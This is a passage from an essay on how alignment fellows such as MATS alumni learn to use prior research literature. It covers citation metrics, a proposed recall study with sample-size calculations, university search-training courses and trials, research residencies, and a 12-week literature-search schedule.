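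Applications also partly predicted who would publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, a statistical model ranked the one who published higher 72% to 78% of the time. These figures are probably too high, because the author tested the model on the same fellows used to build it. For the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications. The author recommends continuing to use that score in selection. This makes sense for MATS, but selecting partly for people who already know how to publish makes the alumni's publication record harder to interpret.

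### What papers and citations measure

A paper adds one to the publication count no matter how little its authors have read. If it has five authors, it counts as a publication for all of them, even though four may never have worked on the related-work section.

Citation counts are an even less direct measure of skill in using prior work. That skill affects which papers a researcher cites, but the counts measure how often later authors cite the researcher. Later authors may cite a paper because it has a useful dataset, a famous co-author or a claim they want to refute.

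The size and growth of a field also affect citation counts. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, and each new paper cites 30 of them. If researchers add 200 papers in a year, the existing papers receive an average of six new citations each. If they add 600, the average is 18, so an author in the faster-growing field gets three times as many citations for work of the same quality.

Overlooking prior work can even increase a paper's citations. If authors give an old idea a new name and the name catches on, later researchers will cite them instead of the people who had the idea first. Casper's complaint about superposition and entanglement was partly about this risk. An author who presents the same idea as a small extension of older work may attract less attention.

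Publication and citation counts show that many MATS fellows finish research and that other people use it, which matters to funders and applicants. But two programs with equal counts could differ greatly in how well their alumni know the literature.

### A study that could compare the routes

A direct comparison would examine papers' reference lists and related-work sections. Researchers would record each lead author's full training history, including unfinished doctorates, bootcamps and other fellowships, and then sort the lead authors into three groups: those with a fellowship but no doctoral study, those with doctoral study but no fellowship, and those with both. If a fellowship adds something to a doctorate, those with both should do better than those with only doctoral study.

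Next, they would match each fellowship paper with a doctoral paper on the same topic, published within about six months of it and in a similar venue. The topic matters because citing most of the relevant work is much easier for a two-year-old technique than for a problem that five fields have studied for decades. The date matters because search tools keep improving. Matching by venue keeps the researchers from comparing forum posts with conference papers, although they could study posts separately.

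For each pair, at least two specialists from different research communities would search separately for relevant earlier papers and combine their lists. They would finalize the combined list before looking at either paper's references, because otherwise they might add a paper just because one of the authors had cited it. They should leave out anything published in the three months before submission, which the authors could reasonably have missed. The specialists won't agree on everything, just as the co-authors in Kim and colleagues' test often disagreed about which papers had helped, so it would be sensible to report recall separately for papers that both specialists considered essential.

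If recall were the only measure, authors could score well by citing everything they could find. So other raters would read each related-work section alongside the closest earlier paper and score how accurately the authors describe that paper and state what is new. They would work from copies without names, affiliations, acknowledgments or phrases such as "our previous work". Afterward, they would guess which route each lead author had taken. If they guessed much better than chance, the blinding would have failed.

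The researchers would also ask authors to say who wrote the related-work section, which of the cited papers they had read, and whether a mentor or an AI tool had found those papers. The answers would help distinguish papers the authors never found from papers they knew about but left out, as happened with causal scrubbing.

It is hard to decide how to adjust for mentors. Some mentors know the literature much better than others, and one who supervises ten of the papers could distort the result for a whole group. But access to a good mentor is part of what a fellowship provides, so adjusting for mentors would remove part of the program's effect. The researchers should report the difference both with and without the adjustment. Professors who supervise doctoral students and also mentor fellows would be especially informative, because both groups learn from the same person.

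Earlier training is simpler to handle because it comes before the program. The analysis should adjust for the author's earlier papers, years of research experience and previous courses. It still can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much someone enjoyed reading papers at age 20.

MATS could account for some of these hidden differences by following the applicants it nearly accepted. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list, according to the selection analysis. Applicants who just missed a place probably resemble those who just got one, so comparing their later papers would give a fairer estimate of what MATS adds. Some people on the list will have joined another fellowship or started a PhD, so the comparison would be between MATS and whatever they did instead, not between MATS and a doctorate specifically.

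### How many papers the study would need

The number of papers depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that average recall is 0.60 in one group and 0.50 in the other. With 20 relevant papers, that is the difference between citing 12 and citing 10. Suppose also that recall has a standard deviation of 0.20 within each group. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The usual formula for the number of papers in each group is

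*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 0.20<sup>2</sup> / (0.60 − 0.50)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 63.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The standard deviation is a guess, so a pilot study would have to estimate it first.

The formula assumes that the papers are independent, but papers with the same mentor probably have similar reference lists. If each mentor supervises *m* of the papers and the correlation between those papers is *c*, the number of papers needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result.

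| Situation | Papers per group |
|---|---|
| Independent papers, recall of 0.60 and 0.50 | 63 |
| Three papers per mentor, correlation 0.2 | 88 |
| Five papers per mentor, correlation 0.2 | 114 |
| A quarter of the fellows have unrecorded doctoral training | 112 |
| Recall of 0.55 and 0.50 | 252 |
| Matched pairs whose recall has a correlation of 0.4 | 38 |

Matching reduces the number because some topics are hard for everyone. If both papers in a pair have low recall, the topic is a likely reason, and comparing papers only within pairs removes the topic's influence.

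MATS's roughly 215 publications might be just enough for a study of this size. Researchers would have to exclude papers whose lead author has doctoral training, keep only one paper from each author, and drop any without a good match. They could probably find 63 papers but would struggle to find 114, and they would need other fellowships' papers to reach 252. Most of the work would go into the lists. If two specialists each spent ten hours per pair, 63 pairs would take 1,260 hours, slightly less than the combined hours of three fellows in a 12-week program.

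## Teaching literature search in weeks or months

A beginner can practice most of the work of a literature review in far less time than a doctorate takes. Stanford University's CS197 is an introduction to computer science research in which each team of students does a project with a mentor. According to *CS 197 · Fall 2026* (2026), the course lasts ten weeks, and the related-work assignment comes in the third week, when a team can still change its question.

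### Stanford's related-work assignment

According to the instructions in Stanford's *Project*, the staff give each team a "nearest neighbor", the published paper closest to its project, and one or two other papers for context. Each student reads the nearest neighbor closely and has to be able to explain in their own words how their project differs from it and why the difference matters.

The students then pick the five most relevant papers from the nearest neighbor's references and skim them for the problem, the main assumption and the main insight. Next they follow citations in both directions, and they can also search for phrases they have picked up. The staff expect each new paper to add little after about 15. Teammates can divide the reading by topic, but they have to explain their papers to each other.

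Next, the team writes the name of each paper on a sticky note and groups the notes on a wall by similar approaches or assumptions. Each cluster of three to seven papers becomes one paragraph about what researchers know on that topic. This makes it hard to write a list of one-sentence summaries, which is what many weak related-work sections are. The finished section has 600 to 700 words and at least 15 citations.

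It also has to contain a "bit flip", in which the students name an assumption that the earlier papers share and explain how their project reverses it. In *Literature Search*, a lecture for the course, Bernstein explains why comparing a project with a single paper isn't enough. Suppose the most similar paper uses an older type of neural network to answer questions about pictures, and the team wants to use a newer one called BERT. The idea looks original next to that paper. But if systems that answer questions about text already use BERT, the team is only extending a known method to pictures, which is a smaller contribution.

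The staff grade how completely the section covers the literature, how well it synthesizes the papers, and whether the bit flip and the writing are clear. Students who ignore the staff's comments lose marks on the final paper. Students also return to the same papers to find an evaluation method to borrow, which gives them another chance to notice a standard baseline.

The staff still do the first part of the search by choosing the starting paper, and they know the area well enough to judge whether a team has missed something. Stanford's *Project Proposal*, from a version of the course that allows two weeks for the assignment, also has a mentor supply several papers. Students therefore practice chaining, close reading and positioning, but not searching from a question without a starting paper.

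A team that stops after about 15 papers may also have covered only one community's work. The staff could fix this by having two students on each team start with papers from different fields, or by giving one of them only a description of the problem.

### Trials of search instruction

Stanford doesn't appear to have tested how well its students search after the course. Most of the experimental evidence comes from librarians teaching students and clinicians in the health sciences.

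*The Effectiveness of Library Instruction for Graduate/Professional Students* (Grabowsky and Weisbrod, 2020) combined 12 studies that tested students before and after instruction. Scores rose by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average student to roughly the 84th percentile of scores before instruction. But this analysis had no control group, so the gain includes anything else the students learned between the tests. The wider review also covers four studies with control groups. The table shows six of the 16 studies, with the two randomized ones at the bottom.

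| Students | Teaching | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chemistry PhD students | 75 minutes a week for a semester | 29 questions at the end of the semester | Average score rose from 47.5 to 74.1 |
| 16 education students | One 70-minute session | 20 multiple-choice questions about six weeks later | Rose from 60.0 to 70.6 |
| 12 education students in Tanzania | Seven full days | True-or-false questions during the course | Rose from 31.8 to 68.7 |
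| 61 pharmacy students | Four sessions in the fall | Seven multiple-choice questions at the end of spring | 78.9 before and 79.9 after, no significant change |
| 97 medical students | One two-hour workshop | Practical test a week later | No significant difference from the control group |
| 132 medical students | Online modules taking 40 to 60 minutes | Their own database searches about a month later | Taught students scored significantly higher |

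The chemistry students are the most similar to new alignment researchers. If their semester had 15 weeks, they received about 19 hours of teaching, equal to half a week of a full-time fellowship. The students in Tanzania improved the most, but they answered true-or-false questions during the course, so they may mainly have remembered what they had just heard.

The type of test probably explains some of the variation. Students outside the health sciences gained 1.43 standard deviations, mostly on tests of factual knowledge. Health science students, who more often had to apply what they had learned, gained 0.60.

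*Educational interventions to improve literature searching skills in the health sciences* (Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 studies that objectively tested search skills. Six had control groups. In one, with 92 medical students, the taught group searched better and made fewer errors. Three others found improvements that were not statistically significant, and one found no improvement. The review lists the sixth under both improvement and no improvement.

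Results for working clinicians are no clearer. In *Effectiveness of educational interventions for improving healthcare professionals' information literacy*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten randomized trials with 1,458 participants. Most of the trials offered only a few hours of teaching, and none used a validated test. The evidence on search skills was inconclusive, largely because the trials reported incomplete results. In a trial with ten hospital residents, those who got only a lecture found two of the 13 relevant articles, while those who also got feedback from librarians found none.

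People can also miss most of the literature even when they use a structured method. *A comparison of patient, intervention, comparison, outcome (PICO)* describes a randomized trial of two templates for turning a clinical problem into a searchable question. The 64 participants had an average recall of 17% with one template and 27% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge gained in training lasts. In *Continuing education for systematic reviews*, librarians who took a workshop scored 70% beforehand, 85% just afterward and 84% at a later follow-up. They were already search professionals, though, and only 101 of the original 137 took the last test. In *Evidence-based medicine training during residency*, a four-hour workshop had no detectable effect on doctors, but their literature searching improved over their residency. Regular practice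 at work may have helped more than the workshop, although the doctors changed in many other ways over that time.

None of these trials involved machine learning papers, which are harder to search in one respect. The medical database MEDLINE labels papers with standard subject headings, so someone who learns the right heading can find papers that use different words. Machine learning has no comparable system, so searchers have to work out the synonyms themselves.

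Programs that try to teach search should test participants' search skills instead of asking them whether they have improved. Hirt and colleagues left out studies that relied on self-ratings because earlier research had found only a weak correlation between people's self-rated and tested search skills.

### Finding papers and judging them

Search instruction doesn't necessarily teach people to judge what they find. *Methods of teaching evidence-based practice* includes a randomized trial related to each skill. In one, a librarian advised some groups of first-year medical and dental students during weekly problem-solving sessions. After six weeks, these students scored higher on a ten-question test than students in groups without a librarian. In the other, third-year medical students who received six hours of training in assessing studies did better on exam questions than classmates who received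 none. Neither trial used a validated test or shows how long the benefit lasted.

A data science course at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) concentrates on judging papers. In CMU's *Literature Review*, students form groups, choose a topic and find four papers on it. The staff randomly assign each student one of the papers to review as a conference reviewer would, separating flaws that undermine the paper's claims from extra experiments that would be nice to have. Students then compare the four papers in two to three pages, get comments, and expand the review to eight papers.

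Summaries and comparisons earn 64 of the 100 points for the final review. The choice of papers earns three, and graders only check that the papers are all on the same topic, so a student could miss the most important paper and still get an excellent grade. The course also bans preprints that haven't appeared elsewhere and anything from before 2020. These rules make the assignment easier to manage, but alignment researchers who followed them would miss forum posts and most of the older work that critics accuse the field of neglecting.

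Someone can learn to chain citations in an afternoon. Learning to judge a paper takes longer because the reader has to know which baselines are standard and which results other researchers have failed to reproduce. A short course can start people on both skills, but a doctorate gives them more practice in judging papers.

### The MATS Residency

The new MATS Residency lasts longer than a fellowship, even one with an extension. It has three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety, Incubation is for founders of research agendas or organizations, and Anchor is for people who want a research position, in MATS's words, "rather than a PhD or postdoc". By late November, MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* listed Anchor's length as one to two years instead of the earlier two.

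Residents get several of the conditions that make a doctorate useful, including time for long projects, colleagues and regular reviews. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, residents submit a summary of their work, their evidence and their next goals at the end of each research block, typically 12 weeks. A panel of MATS staff and outside advisors reviews the summary. A two-year resident would have about eight of these reviews. Anchor residents also check in with a peer every two weeks after the first block and have a larger review after a year.

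Anchor residents don't get a doctoral-style supervisor. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* calls the advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight", and residents mostly decide for themselves when to ask for feedback. MATS doesn't mention a literature exam, a thesis or a degree. It also doesn't want residents to write on a fixed schedule, which protects their concentration but may let them go longer without having to explain how their results differ from other people's.

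The application has a similar gap. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* asks Anchor applicants for a research plan, a theory of change and evidence of independent work. Only Incubation applicants have to explain what is novel about their proposal. Applicants don't need a PhD or publications, but MATS wants Anchor residents who already know AI safety well. The Residency could therefore replace a postdoc or the later years of a PhD for some people, but it is less suitable for someone who has never learned to review a literature.

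It is too early to know how well the Residency works. MATS planned to interview shortlisted applicants in the first week of December 2026, make offers by the end of the year and start the program in early 2027. The next application window opens in March.

Anthropic also recruited for a residency this fall, with applications closing on November 22. It lasts six weeks to six months and is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers from other fields. Unlike MATS's residents, Anthropic's each get a mentor who meets them regularly, along with set time for self-study. They work on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, so they may need to do less searching.

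### What programs could add, and at what cost

The Residency is an expensive way to give people time to read. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, so a two-year position costs $310,000 to $570,000 before benefits and computing. Fellowships could add training in how to use prior work for much less.

The cheapest option is probably to add a page on prior work to the research plan. The fellow would name the three closest papers, say in a sentence how the project differs from each, list the standard baselines, and give the search terms they tried from at least two fields. If the page took eight hours, it would use 2% of a ten-week fellowship and, at the $5,000 monthly stipend that MATS paid in autumn 2026, would cost about $230 in stipend per fellow. MATS tells applicants that research managers already give feedback on plans, and someone from a neighboring field could check this page.

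Stanford's course shows that beginners can complete a longer version of this task, but not that doing so improves their projects. MATS could test this by requiring the page from a random half of its fellows and having specialists measure the recall of every fellow's final reference list. In a cohort of 120, each group would have 60 fellows, almost enough to detect a ten-point difference in recall under the assumptions used earlier.

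An academic co-mentor would be harder to provide because experts' time is scarce. Two hours at the start of each project and two on the draft would add up to 400 hours for 100 projects. The most relevant evidence, the trial in which librarians joined student groups, is only loosely comparable. The co-mentor should come from a different research community than the main mentor.

Experts could instead write surveys of each research area. If three experts spent 100 hours each on a survey and it saved each fellow ten hours of searching and screening, it would save time overall after more than 30 fellows had used it. Surveys can cover several vocabularies, but someone has to keep them up to date, and fellows who rely on them get less practice in searching. No study seems to have measured how much surveys help new alignment researchers.

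For people already doing a PhD, a fellowship is another option that takes little time, since twelve weeks is about 6% of a four-year doctorate. The student gets a mentor who knows current alignment research and can still ask a supervisor or committee about older work. No one has shown that combining the two improves how people use prior work, and starting a PhD only for this purpose would make little sense.

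### A schedule for a 12-week project

Fellows can follow this schedule without waiting for their program to change. It spreads the work on earlier papers over a 480-hour, full-time project.

| Time | Main work | Hours on prior work |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, first day | First search | 8 |
| Rest of week 1 | Small test experiments and choice of question | 0 |
| Week 2 | Close reading and a draft comparison | 40 |
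| Weeks 3–8 | Experiments, with half an hour a week for new papers | 3 |
| Week 9, first day | Second search | 8 |
| Rest of week 9 and week 10 | Missing baselines and final experiments | 0 |
| Weeks 11–12 | Paper and poster | 0 |

The total is 59 hours, or about 12% of the project. It doesn't include revising the related-work section in the last two weeks.

On the first day, the fellow spends an hour describing the problem without jargon and listing the terms that other fields might use for it. A language model can help with this. The fellow then spends two hours searching and chaining citations, and three hours screening 60 abstracts. In the last two hours, they write half a page on the three closest papers and what the project would add to them. If somebody has already run the experiment, the fellow has lost a day and can choose another question or replicate the result as an exercise.

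In the second week, the fellow reads ten papers for two hours each and spends 12 hours reproducing one result or baseline from the closest paper. The fellow then spends four hours sorting the papers into clusters, as Stanford's students do, and the last four drafting 600 words of related work. The fellow should write this without a language model, because the draft shows whether they have understood the papers. The mentor reads it, preferably along with someone from another field.

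The second search comes in week 9 because by then the fellow knows much more about what to look for. The main claim may have changed, and the close reading will have turned up new search terms. The fellow also still has a week and a half to run a missing baseline before the writing starts.

It also gives the fellow a rough check on the first search. Suppose the first search found 16 relevant papers and the second finds six more, four of which existed before the project began. The first search found 16 of at least 20 relevant papers available at the time, so its recall was at most 80%. The fellow can check which search terms would have found the other four and start with those on the next project.

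If the mentor supplies a reading list, the fellow should still do the first day's search but spend it on other fields' terms.
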